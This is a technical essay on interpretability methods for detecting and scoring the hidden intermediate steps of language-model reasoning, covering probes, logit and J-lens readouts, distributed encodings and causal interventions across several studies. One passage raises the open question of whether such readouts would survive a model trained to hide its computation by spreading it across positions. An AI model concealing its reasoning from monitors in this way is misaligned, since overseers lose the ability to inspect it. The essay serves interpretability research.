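R² also needs a baseline, as a recent example shows. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the model sequences of numbers in which the differences between neighbours start to repeat partway through. The model had to find the right difference and add it to the last number. Its predictions reached an R² of 0.9958 with an average error of 4.27, and the researchers describe this as strong pattern recognition.

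But the differences run only from −9 to 9, excluding zero, so repeating the last number would give an average error of about 5. If the final numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 999, repeating would also give an R² of about 0.9996, higher than the model's. The model's R² is therefore almost no evidence of whether it found the difference, and its average error is only a little lower than that from repeating the last number. The researchers' later experiments inside the model provide stronger evidence.

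### What the next step needs

The argument for exact match is that later steps usually need the exact value. In the running sum, the model has to add 7 to 42, and if it holds 41 instead, it gets 48 rather than 49. Similarly, Brauer and colleagues have a model recall a number and add it to another number in the prompt, so an error of one in the recalled number makes the answer wrong by one. Levy and Geva point out that even 1% noise can turn 120 into 121. They suggest that models might store digits separately because digits are less sensitive to such noise.

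Exact match also becomes harder as the range of possible values grows, so exact-match counts from different problems are hard to compare. *States Hidden in Hidden States* (2024) used probes to look for running totals in long additions. When the researchers moved from 10 possible totals to three-digit sums with 100 to 400 possible totals, exact prediction fell sharply after the second addition. Identifying one total out of 10 takes 3.3 bits, while identifying one out of 400 takes 8.6, so probes with a lower exact score could still have recovered more information.

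The argument for partial credit is that some steps don't need the exact value. To decide whether 42 is more than 30, 41 is as good as 42. A natural rule is to accept a readout if the next step would give the same result:

f(readout) = f(42)

where f is the next step. Here is how the four wrong readouts do:

| Next step | 41 | 40 | 400 | −42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 7 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
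| Is it more than 30? | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Round to the nearest ten | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Is it even? | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Square it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

No single tolerance can reproduce this table, because the closest readout, 41, fails when the next step is to check whether the number is even, while 400 passes.

If a problem calls for only an estimate, we can work backwards from the final answer to find the tolerance for each intermediate result. Suppose the final answer to the running sum has to be within 5% of 49, or within 2.45. Adding 7 doesn't change the size of an error, so 42 can also be off by 2.45, and 41 and 40 both pass. Multiplying by 2 doubles an error, so the 21 before that step can be off by only about 1.2. If the last step were to subtract 40 instead, the answer would be 2, and 5% of that is 0.1. The model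 would then need exactly 42, even though the problem still calls for only an estimate.

Chowdhury and colleagues used linear probes to read the hidden difference in their sequences, and the R² levelled off above 0.8. For values between −9 and 9, an R² of 0.8 means errors of about 2.5, so rounding would give the exact difference only about 16% of the time if the errors follow a bell curve. The next step, an addition, needs the exact difference, so the probe result can't show that the model had it. But when the researchers transplanted the state at the probed position into a run on a sequence of 100s, along with the attention signals that point the model to it, the model became more likely to output 100 plus the correct difference. The state probably held the difference more precisely than the probe could read it.

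In the study by Yuchi and colleagues, comparing the probe's two estimates became less reliable once the numbers were within a factor of two of each other. A rough value is therefore enough to compare 42 with 400 but may not be enough to compare 42 with 45. A model also might not use rough values even when they would be enough. When Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to compare numbers that differed in a single digit, it was wrong for 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% that differed in the tens and 8% that differed in the hundreds. If it had compared rough sizes, it should have made by far the most errors on pairs that differed only in the units.

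Scoring by the next step has two drawbacks. It relies on the reference solution, but a model that solves the problem another way may need a different precision. Easy steps can also be passed by chance. A random number has a 50% chance of giving the right answer to "Is it even?", and a random number from 1 to 999 has a 97% chance of being more than 30. The matched control values therefore have to go through the same test. Even then, a pass shows only that the state holds enough information for that step, not that it holds 42.

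To get a single score, a researcher could give partial answers less than proportional credit. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) describes official Vietnamese exams that do this, and interprets it as withholding credit for unreliable knowledge. Squaring the component scores has this effect, leaving 0.69 for 41, 0.44 for −42 and 0.11 for 400, but the exponent is as arbitrary as the weights. A more informative report gives the share of exact matches first, then the shares for sign, size and digits separately, each next to its own baseline. If the exact value is correct in 30% of steps and the number of digits in 92%, the second figure is weak evidence of partial knowledge when always answering "three digits" gets 90%.

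## How should a value spread over several tokens or layers be scored?

The scoring rules so far judge one readout at a time. But the 42 in the running sum might appear at many sites, or one token position might hold part of it and another the rest. There are four main possibilities:

| Arrangement | Example | What one site shows |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant copies | The states at "2", "+", "7" and "=" all hold 42 | The whole value |
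| Separate parts | One position holds the 4 tens and another the 2 units | Part of the value |
| Weak evidence | Each of 100 sites slightly favours 42 over 43 | Almost nothing |
| Joint encoding | Two sites hold numbers that give 42 only in combination | Nothing |

Separate parts, weak evidence and joint encodings are all *distributed encodings*, because recovering the value either requires combining sites or works much better when they are combined. Redundant copies are not distributed encodings, because the value can be recovered from any one copy.

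### Redundant copies

There is a clear case of redundancy in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*. Liang and Pan trained small CODI-style models, with three layers, to apply this rule repeatedly:

s₁ = x₁

s_t = (s_{t−1} × x_t + 1) mod 50

For the inputs 4, 17 and 3, the intermediate value is (4 × 17 + 1) mod 50 = 19, and the answer is (19 × 3 + 1) mod 50 = 8. The model takes six latent steps between reading the inputs and answering.

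When the researchers stopped the answer position from attending to the latent steps and the markers on either side of them, accuracy fell to 3.8% on problems the model otherwise got right. Reopening each of the first four steps on its own restored accuracy to 87%, 97%, 94% and 80%, and reopening each of the last two restored it to 47% and 28%. A single early step was usually enough to recover the answer, which would not happen if each step held a different part of the intermediate value.

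A count of solution steps should include 19 only once, since all its copies represent the same step. Copies also complicate tests of whether the model uses a value. Liang and Pan replaced the state at one latent step with the state from a problem that had a different intermediate value but the same last input. The model then gave the other problem's answer 80% of the time when they replaced the first latent step, but only 0.5% of the time when they replaced the fifth, although the intermediate value could still be read there with the logit lens. The answer position could presumably still get the original value from earlier steps.

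### A value that no single site reveals

Suppose the last digit of a hidden value is v, and all ten digits are equally likely. One position holds a random digit a, and another holds b = (v − a) mod 10. If v is 2, the pair could be 8 and 4, or 9 and 3, or any of eight others. In bits,

I(v; a) = 0

I(v; b) = 0

I(v; a, b) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3

The 8 alone leaves every value of v equally likely, because b could be anything. The best possible probe at either position is therefore right 10% of the time. A decoder that reads both positions can recover v every time by adding the two values mod 10, which here gives (8 + 4) mod 10 = 2.

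An any-site rule doesn't help. A lens at the two positions shows 8 and 4, and v appears only when one of the digits is 0. v therefore appears in 19% of problems, no more often than a random wrong digit.

A linear probe over both positions also fails, for the same reason that a linear probe can't output products. Its score for the answer 0 minus its score for the answer 5 has the form f(a) + g(b), so this difference has the same total over the pairs (0, 0) and (5, 5) as over (0, 5) and (5, 0). To be correct on all four pairs, the probe would need a positive total for the first two, where the answer is 0, and a negative total for the other two, where the answer is 5.

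A probe with one hidden unit for each of the 100 pairs gets every answer right, but it does the addition itself, like the earlier probe that added 4 and 17. As before, we can check for this by training the same probe on a result the model doesn't need, such as (a − b) mod 10. If the probe learns that result just as well, its success on the sum is not evidence that the model computed the sum.

The polynomial task shows how a joint probe could mislead. In the example above, the latent steps hold the 19, but linear probes mostly couldn't find the last input, 3, there. The model sends that input almost directly to the answer position. When Liang and Pan corrupted the last input, restoring the correct states at the latent steps never repaired the answer, but restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer always did. A joint probe that read a latent step and the position of the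 3 could calculate the answer, 8, before the model had combined the two numbers.

### Maximum, mean, sum or joint probe

If s_i(v) is the score of value v at site i, the simplest ways to combine n sites are

maximum: max over i of s_i(v)

sum: Σ s_i(v)

mean: (1/n) Σ s_i(v)

Here is how they treat some made-up probabilities for 42 at ten sites:

| Case | Maximum | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at one site, zero elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
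| 90% at all ten sites | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 9% at all ten sites | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Zero at every site, but recoverable jointly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An any-site rule uses the maximum, which gives one copy the same score as ten. The maximum suits redundant copies but ignores weak evidence, and chance inflates it more as the number of sites grows. The sum and the mean can't distinguish one clear copy from weak evidence at every site. They rank the candidates within a problem identically, because the sum is the mean times the number of sites. But if the sum is compared with a fixed cut-off, longer prompts pass more easily because they have more sites.

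Adding up scores works best when the sites make independent errors. Suppose the margin between 42 and 43 averages 0.5 at each site, with a standard deviation of 2. Over n independent sites, the average total margin grows in proportion to n but its standard deviation only in proportion to √n, so

P(42 beats 43) = Φ(0.5 × √n / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. This gives 60% for one site, 84% for 16 and 99% for 100. If the errors at any two sites have a correlation of 0.5, however, the probability never exceeds 64%, no matter how many sites there are. Neighbouring layers are likely to be correlated, so adding more of them may contribute little.

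The score also depends on whether the researcher adds probabilities or their logarithms. Suppose 42 has a probability of 90% at one site and 0.01% at each of nine others, while a rival has 0.1% at each of the ten. Adding probabilities puts 42 ahead (0.901 against 0.01). Adding logarithms puts the rival ahead (−69 against −83), because each site with a very low probability counts heavily against 42. Adding logarithms makes sense if every site should hold some evidence of the value, but not if only a few sites hold it.

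A joint probe can learn which sites matter and can in principle recover all four arrangements, but it needs many labelled examples. Ten sites from DeepSeek V3 contain 71,680 numbers, so a linear probe trained on a few thousand problems could fit even random labels perfectly.

### An average over layers

Liang and Pan averaged logit-lens probabilities over all layers. For the intermediate value in the two-step task, the average ranged from 0.36 to 0.71 across the six latent steps. Their linear probes, which read each layer separately, were almost always right from the second layer onward, so these averages may not mean that the model was unsure of the value. If a value has probability 0 after the first of three layers and 1 after the other two, its average is 0.67.

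The averaging is less likely to explain the results on longer problems. With three steps, both intermediate values usually appeared, though in some training runs only the last one did. With four or more, only the last one or two appeared, and separate probes at each depth gave the same result. A 31-step problem has 30 intermediate values, so counting those that appeared gives a score of 3% or 7%.

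A count this low doesn't necessarily mean the model failed. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of the information about the previous value is lost. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and so lose some information. The answer therefore depends mostly on the last few steps, and a model can do well without tracking the rest exactly.

With a prime modulus such as 41, no step loses information. In that case, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a second task built from lookup tables, where they could directly control how many steps lost information. The share of steps found can therefore depend on how much of the history the answer needs, as well as on how the model reasons.

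### Adding up scores over filler tokens

Brauer and colleagues expected a value to recur across a row of filler tokens, so they added its scores together. They tested four tasks:

- Recall one number and add another from the prompt, as in "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?"
- Recall the atomic numbers of two elements and add them.
- Recall the name of a capital or an element and give one of its letters.
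- Solve a short system of equations, with nothing to recall.

They applied the logit lens at every filler position in layers 30 to 60. For each token v in problem e, the score is

S_e(v) = Σ [ P_e(v | site) − P̄(v | site) ]

P_e is the lens's probability for the token at a site, and P̄ is the average of that probability over all problems. The sum includes only the 30 tokens with the largest differences at each site, so a value that always ranks 31st scores zero. The method can therefore add up moderately weak evidence, but it misses very weak evidence.

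They then gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to a judge, either Claude Haiku 4.5 or the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge didn't see the question or the model's answer. The table shows how often the hidden value was among the two highest-scoring tokens without a judge, and how often it was among the judge's first two guesses. For sums of atomic numbers, both numbers had to be included. The last three columns cover only problems the model answered correctly.

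| Task | Model | Accuracy without and with filler | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recalled number | DeepSeek V3 | 54%, 72% | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Two atomic numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 21%, 24% | 35% | 51% | 82% |
| Two atomic numbers | Kimi K2 | 27%, 36% | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 61%, 70% | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 69%, 75% | 62% | 84% | 90% |
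| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31%, 61% | 82% | 83% | 83% |

The main results therefore range from 35% to 85% without a judge and from 82% to 94% with the better judge. For Kimi K2.5, a successor trained to reason in writing, both atomic numbers were in the top two 81% of the time without a judge.

In one example list, the Chinese word for boron, element 5, has the highest summed score, 37.3. Each site contributes less than 1, so the word must have scored at 38 or more sites. "Neptune" follows with 13.5, "93" with 8.7 and "5" with 6.1. Neptunium is element 93, so the question was presumably about these two elements. The list also contains "Californ", which may represent the sum of 5 and 93, since californium is element 98.

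Subtracting the average usually helps but can hurt. With ten dots as filler, it raised Sonnet's success on atomic numbers from 74% to 82%. With ten counting tokens, the share of problems in which both numbers were among Haiku's first ten guesses fell from 91% to 79%. Numbers are common at every site when the filler is a count, so subtracting the average also removes some of the signal.

#### Values compete for places

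The parts of a calculation compete for the top places in a single list, so if both atomic numbers have to be in the top two, there is no room for their sum. In the DeepSeek V3 problems that failed this test, the first number was still in the list 92.5% of the time and the second 77.0%, typically in third place. Of these lists, 98.4% contained the sum or a number within 1 of one of the atomic numbers, compared with 11% expected by chance.

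Reading each number at its own site might have worked better than using the combined list. With ten dots, the first atomic number was the top-ranked integer in 78.7% of problems at its best site, and the second was in 57.8% at a different site. A J-lens had the same best sites and nearly the same accuracies. Reading those two sites would find both numbers in at least 36.5% of problems, and in 45% if the misses are independent. The combined list had both numbers in its top two in 34.0% of problems. The best sites were chosen using the same problems on which their accuracy was measured, so the true advantage is somewhat smaller.

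The equations have three intermediate values, so a top-2 rule can find at most 67% of them. It found the three values in 11%, 82% and 61% of problems respectively, an average of 51%. A top-10 rule found them in 64%, 97% and 93%, an average of 85%. When the middle value wasn't first in the list, the next value in the chain was first in 67% of cases, the final answer in 14%, and an unrelated number in only 5%. Most misses under a strict cut-off therefore occurred because other numbers from the same calculation ranked higher.

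Longer filler also changed the order of the list. In the task with one recalled number, that number ranked first 66% of the time with 10 filler dots but only 41% of the time with 100. It was in the top ten about 96% of the time in both cases.

#### What the judge adds

The judge wasn't simply guessing. When Brauer and colleagues gave Sonnet a list from another DeepSeek V3 problem, it never had both atomic numbers among its first two guesses. They also tried two finer controls on the same task:

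| Tokens given to Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 82% | 90% |
| Numbers only | 36% | 73% |
| Full list, with the two right numbers replaced by random ones | 39% | 28% |

Their conclusion that the judge selects numbers from the list and doesn't generate them seems too strong. When both correct numbers were replaced, Sonnet still named both in 39% of the DeepSeek V3 problems, more than the 35% found without any judge. It must have worked them out, most likely from the names of the elements.

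Those names are in the question. A judge given "boron" can supply the 5 even if the model never recalled it, so the 82% partly measures how well the model's states preserve the question. The same could happen in the letter task, where "Haryana" is enough to suggest its capital, Chandigarh, but the researchers ran these two controls only on atomic numbers. In the equations, where the variable names are meaningless, the judges added almost nothing. The rates without a judge are therefore safer to use as a count of steps.

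#### Wrong answers

With ten dots, both atomic numbers were in the top two more often when the model answered wrongly. This happened in 34% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones for DeepSeek V3, and in 72% and 82% for Kimi K2. The correct sum was in the top two in 22% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones for DeepSeek V3, and in 11% and 0.7% for Kimi K2.

Brauer and colleagues interpret this as a failure to add numbers that the models had recalled. That fits the data, although the search covered only the correct sum and would have missed an incorrect one. The higher rate for the two atomic numbers doesn't show that recall was better, because the sum competed with them less. For capitals, the name was in the list less often when the answer was wrong (48% versus 58% for DeepSeek V3), so the models probably failed to recall it in some of those cases.

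#### Transplanting the filler

In the same study, the researchers tested whether these filler positions affect the answer. A model stores keys and values for each position in a cache, which later positions read through attention. The researchers ran the model on two problems, copied the cache entries at the filler positions from the first (the donor) into the second, and let the model continue the second.

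They tried this transplant on 500 pairs of problems that added the same number to different recalled facts, with 100 dots of filler. The donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place on average, and the model gave it as its answer 13% of the time. In 409 pairs of equation problems, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th. The model's answer changed in 35% of those pairs but became the donor's answer in only 6%, so the transplant disrupted the calculation more often than it replaced the result.

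To test whether the location of each atomic number mattered, they used pairs that differed in only one of the two elements. With 50 dots there were 53 filler positions, and they selected those where the lens ranked the relevant number first in at least one layer on more than 15% of problems.

| Positions transplanted | Rise in rank, first number | Rise in rank, second number |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 | 58 |
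| Those where the lens found the number (12 for the first, 16 for the second) | 65 | 49 |
| All the others | 12 | 12 |

Most of the effect came from the positions where the lens found the number. Stricter thresholds selected fewer positions and weakened this pattern, as we'd expect if each number is spread over several positions. The effects of the two groups of positions (65 and 12) also add up to more than the total (70), so we can't assign each position a fixed share of the number.

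These tasks were not adversarial. Brauer and colleagues leave open whether their method would still work on a model trained to hide its computation by spreading it out, for instance by splitting a digit as in the example above.

### Numbers split into several tokens

Some numbers span several tokens because the vocabulary has no single token for them. As noted earlier, a lens can't rank 42 if the model has one token per digit.

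The easiest solution is *first-token matching*, which searches for "4". This is nearly useless in the running sum because the prompt already contains a 4 and the final answer, 49, also starts with one. So do 111 of the numbers from 1 to 999, including 43, which therefore no longer works as a matched control. Controls have to start with a different digit, and even then a hit shows only that the first digit is right.

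Brauer and colleagues used a looser version of this for names. A token counted if it contained an accepted English or Chinese name or was itself part of one, with a minimum of four letters for English. This rule correctly accepts "Californ" for californium, but it would also accept "Port" for both Port Louis and Port Moresby.

*Joint scoring* uses all the tokens:

ln p(42) = ln p(4) + ln p(2 | 4)

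If p(4) is 0.5, p(2 | 4) is 0.6 and p(3 | 4) is 0.1, then 42 has a probability of 0.30 and 43 has 0.05. The first token cancels out of the log-probability margin between them, so this comparison tests only the second digit. Every extra token lowers the total probability, so the controls need the same number of tokens as the correct value.

It is hard to get p(2 | 4), the probability of "2" given that "4" came first, from a hidden state because a lens gives one ranking that doesn't depend on the previous token. Multiplying the separate probabilities of "4" and "2" gives 24 the same score as 42. A researcher could write "4" into the text and let the model continue, but the model might calculate the second digit at that point. Training a separate probe for each digit, as Levy and Geva did, avoids both problems but requires labelled examples.

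A reader can usually guess the right order for two words that appear as separate tokens, such as "prompt injection" in the J-lens readouts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Digits are harder to order because "4" and "2" could be 42 or 24.

The paper's template lens avoids this problem, but for numbers it would need a direction for every candidate, which means 9,000 directions for four-digit numbers alone. The researchers think their methods for longer words and phrases can probably be improved.

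#### Keeping only single-token numbers

Many studies avoid the problem by using only single-token values. Gurnee and colleagues did this in their main comparison of lenses, and Lu and colleagues kept only single-digit values when they studied Huginn. This makes the search cleaner, but the resulting count describes only single-token values.

In a model with one token for each number up to 999, the single-token filter removes larger numbers, and often negative numbers and decimals too. In a model with one token per digit, it keeps only the values from 0 to 9, which are much easier to guess by chance. Two models can therefore have different samples from the same set of problems. To compare them, a researcher should use only the steps that pass the filter in both.

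Dropping whole problems has a larger effect than dropping single steps. If each value independently has a 20% chance of exceeding 999, only 33% of five-step problems remain (0.8 to the fifth power). The remaining problems have smaller numbers and are probably easier, so the model may encode more of their steps.

If a study reports how many steps its filter removed, readers can calculate limits on the share of all steps that the model encodes. Suppose a study starts with 800 steps, keeps the 500 with single-token values and finds 300 of those, or 60%. The share for all 800 steps is between 37.5%, if the model encodes none of the 300 removed steps, and 75%, if it encodes all of them.

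## Must the model use a value for its step to count?

Under the *broad standard* used so far, a step counts if a readout recovers its value, whether from one site or from many. The *strict standard* also requires that changing the value changes the answer as the solution predicts. If v is the value and f stands for the remaining steps, replacing v with v′ should change the answer from f(v) to f(v′). Changing 21 to 22 in the running sum should therefore produce 51, while an answer of 12 would mean that the edit had only disrupted the calculation.

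People mostly treat a step count as evidence of how a model reasons, but models carry a lot of information they don't need. The strict standard gives no credit for a value like the country in Merin's prompts. A probe could read the country at a token where replacing the whole state didn't change the answer.

The broad standard suits someone who monitors a model for hidden knowledge. They want to know about a value even if it doesn't affect this answer, because it may affect the next one. Reading a state also doesn't change the model's computation, while editing one can produce a state the model would never reach by itself.

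### Three interventions on one prompt

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes the test prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer 8, the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. There are three main ways to test whether the model uses this value.

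*Ablation* removes the value. If v is the J-lens direction for "spider", scaled to length one, the edited state is

h_new = h − (v · h) v

If the state had a component of 5 along v, it has none after ablation. We then run the later layers and measure how much less likely "8" has become. A large drop shows that the answer depended on something along v. But the solution doesn't give a number of legs for an unspecified animal, so ablation alone can't meet the strict standard.

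*Activation patching* copies a state from another run:

1. Run the model on a similar prompt about an ant and save the hidden state at one site.
2. Run it on the spider prompt and replace the state at the same site with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers run and check whether the answer is now 6.

This gives a definite prediction, but the patch replaces the whole state. At a late layer, the saved state may already contain the 6, and then the patch would transplant the answer rather than the ant. The cache transplants over filler tokens described earlier carry the same risk.

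The *coordinate swap* changes only two directions:

1. Put the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix V.
2. Compute c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The two numbers in c measure how much of each vector the state contains.
3. Exchange them, which gives h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c), where σ(c) is c with its two entries reversed.
4. Do this at every token position over a range of layers, and let the model answer.

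If the state contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it now contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything outside those two directions stays the same. In the experiment, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

### How often the swap redirects the answer

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap on 50 factual prompts with one hidden step each. They picked the replacement at random from the same category and counted a swap as successful only if the replacement's answer became the model's top choice. The swap succeeded on 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The gap is only eight prompts, so it is weak evidence that larger models rely more on such steps.

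Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model still had to look up the number of legs. If the "ant" vector partly encoded "6", so that the swap supplied the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The running sum provides a neater check. In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers swapped 63 into two different steps. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the top answer (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 made it 133 (63 × 2 + 7). If the edit only pushed a favoured number towards the output, both swaps would have had the same result. The researchers also found a "doubled" direction, and replacing it with "tripled" produced 70 again (21 × 3 + 7). In this one example, both intermediate values and the multiplication between them pass the strict test.

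A broader ablation suggests that the model relies on these directions for hidden steps in general. At each position, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions, except those for tokens the model was about to write. Removing them over the widest range of layers cut accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero, but changed most predictions of ordinary text much less. Performance on school arithmetic fell far more when the model had to answer directly than when it could write out its working. However, the ablation doesn't show which value a given answer needed.

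On two-step questions, ablating a J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction for the same word, and J-lens swaps succeeded substantially more often. Barez and colleagues consider the two older lenses largely useless for intervention. That may be too strong, since ablating the older lenses' directions still had about half the effect.

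#### The part of a probe that matters

Probes find directions without any lens, so the researchers could use them to test whether the J-lens directions are special. They split each of their probes for hidden steps, such as "China", into two parts. One is the *J-space part*, the combination of 25 J-lens vectors that accounts for little of the probe's variance, and the other is the remainder. They then swapped each hidden step for an alternative, such as China for another country, along one part at a time on 90 prompts.

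Swapping the J-space part redirected the answer on 61% of prompts, about the same as swapping the plain J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder did so on only 28%. That effect could still have passed through the J-space, because later layers could respond to the changed remainder by writing "France" in the lens directions. When the researchers blocked this route by holding the lens coordinates at their values from the unedited run, the success rate of the remainder swap fell to 6%.

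So a probe can recover a value mostly from components that have little influence on the answer. The share of variance a component explains doesn't show how much it influences the answer either. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction found by averaging Jacobians may explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance in hidden states.

The contrast is less striking than it looks, for two reasons. The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so they have some built-in advantage in changing outputs. Holding the coordinates fixed also keeps "China" in place, and "China" may outweigh the altered remainder. The remainder seldom redirects the answer while "China" is intact (6%), but the model may still use it for something.

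### Two mismatches between showing and using

In the examples so far, the value appears in the lens and the model uses it, but Gurnee and colleagues also found tasks where one happens without the other. In one experiment, the model read a passage in a language the text never named, such as Spanish. The researchers then gave it different tasks and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens. In another, the model read text with fixed-width lines, and they swapped every number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties at all positions.

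| Task | Does the value show in the lens? | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | None: fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway | Yes | None: the French sentence still stands out |
| Continue the text with lines of the same width | No | None: the lines break at the same point |
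| State the length of a line | Yes | 46 becomes 65 |
| Give the first letter of that length | Yes, at more positions | "F" becomes "S" |

The pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line width. "Spanish" and its counterparts appeared at similar rates in all four language tasks, so they would get credit in all four under a broad count but in only two under a strict one.

Still, the model may use some representation of Spanish when it continues the passage. The swap covered only the question, so the model could still attend to the Spanish words in the passage. The result shows only that the model doesn't need the "Spanish" that the lens finds at the question.

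With line width, both tests come out negative, although the model must be tracking the length. They miss it because both are limited to the lens's directions. A researcher who searched with the J-lens and then confirmed the result with a J-lens swap would therefore confidently conclude, wrongly, that the model does not track the length.

The stated line length also shows that the strict standard needs its own match criterion. The swap maps 46 to 66, but the model answered 65. That answer fails an exact match but passes with a tolerance of 5%, while the first letter, "S", matches the prediction exactly.

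### Two stored values in a latent reasoning model

A forum post describes a patching study of a CODI model, based on Llama 3.2 1B, that solved word problems with two intermediate values. In the recruiting problem mentioned earlier, a team of 3 gains 5 members and all 8 then recruit 2 people each, so the values are 8 and 16. The logit lens showed the first value at the third latent vector and the second at the fifth, with high probability even on problems the model got wrong.

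The researchers then replaced single latent vectors with averages over other problems. When those problems had the same intermediate value, accuracy didn't change. When they had a different value, accuracy fell notably, but only for the third and fifth vectors. The comparison is well designed because averaging removes most of what the other problems don't share. The model can evidently do without the rest of the original vector as long as the value is right.

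Accuracy could still fall merely because the change disrupted the model, so they also checked which answer it predicted. They replaced the fifth vector with an average vector for a different second value. The model then gave the answer implied by that value much more often than it did with a random vector there, though still not very often.

The model could also get the answer from the original numbers, which were still in the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers averaged the prompt's hidden states over 50 versions of each problem with different numbers. This kept the form of the problem but blurred its numbers, and the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on the intact problems. Vectors averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, but vectors with different values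 didn't help.

The two stored values are therefore enough for some correct answers, but the model normally also uses the prompt. Editing one latent vector leaves the prompt unchanged, which probably explains why the edit so often failed to change the answer. These results all come from templates with exactly two intermediate values, where the researchers knew which vector to edit.

### A correct count behind a wrong answer

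In the opposite case, a probe recovers a value that the model's answer contradicts. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Qwen2.5-3B and 7B answered correctly. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B always answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14.

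Venkatesh trained linear probes on the state at the last token, using lists of 3 to 15 words. In Llama-3.2-1B, the R² was 0.997 at the layer where the wrong answer became fixed. For counts from 3 to 15, this means a typical error of 0.2. If the errors follow a bell curve, rounding gives the exact count about 98% of the time. In Llama-3.2-3B, the R² was 0.95 at the layer that determined the answer, which means a typical error of 0.84 and, again assuming a bell curve, an exact count only 45% of the time.

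According to Venkatesh, the models hold the right count until a late multilayer perceptron overwrites it. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens showed "8" becoming the top-ranked number just after the perceptron in layer 14. If this perceptron were only hiding the correct count, removing it should change the model's answer for ten apples to 10. Setting its output to zero left that answer at 8, and changed the answers for 12 and 15 apples from 8 to 16. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the responsible perceptron's output with its average on lists of different words changed the answer for ten apples from 14 to 11. With the same replacement, the model correctly answered 11 for eleven apples. These interventions therefore revealed some sign of a roughly correct count in the larger model, and none in the smaller one.

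The probe's accuracy also has a simpler explanation. Each extra apple in these lists makes the prompt one word longer, so a probe that read the prompt's length would do just as well. There were also only 13 lists to train and test on. The logit lens in Llama-3.2-1B showed 12 entering layer 14 for every list length reported from 7 to 15, which we wouldn't expect if the model were passing the count to its output. A better test would keep the lists at 15 words and vary how many of the words are "apple".

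The 10 still qualifies as encoded under the broad standard. The ablations can't show whether it meets the strict standard, because they removed the component that writes the wrong answer and didn't alter the count. To test the count, a researcher would have to edit the state along the probe's direction, say from 10 to 5, and see whether the answer changed.

### Why a failed edit doesn't prove disuse

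A model may have backup copies of a value, which is probably why replacing the fifth latent step in Liang and Pan's small models almost never changed the answer. Editing every position at once changes the copies too, but the model may still recompute the value from the prompt, as CODI seems to do.

The edit may also use the wrong direction. Gurnee and colleagues in effect tested this by applying sixteen functions to countries, months, animals and number words. For France, the prompts asked for facts such as the capital, language and continent, and a single swap of France for China should have changed every answer. Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of 48 for number words. Yet the model usually still gave the right answer for the original number, so it must have used that number in some form. The researchers suggest that the model handles small integers outside the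 J-space, or that its working representation of them doesn't line up with the lens vectors.

This is the study's most worrying result for counting steps in arithmetic, because a strict count based on J-lens swaps could give a score of zero to small numbers that the model is plainly using. The successful swaps of 21 and 42 show that the method can work on numbers, but they come from a single sum.

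Words that span several tokens cause a similar problem. Swapping the first-token vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven did not change the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake*, but swapping the template lens's directions for the whole names changed the answer from "Russian" to "German".

The result of a swap also depends on how strongly the state encodes the original concept. If a state contains 1.2 units of "seven" and 1 of "nine", exchanging the two coordinates barely changes it, so the swap will fail whether or not the model uses the number. This fits the finding that most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Doubling the size of every edit raised the successes from 76 to 101 of 192. But doubling can overshoot. A state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with −3 and 9, which may be unlike anything the model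 normally produces.

Finally, the edit may be made at the wrong layers. Swapping the 4 or the 17 in the running sum had essentially no effect, and the researchers conclude that the first addition happens outside the J-space. But the swaps covered only the upper half of the layers, and the model may have finished using the two numbers before that point.

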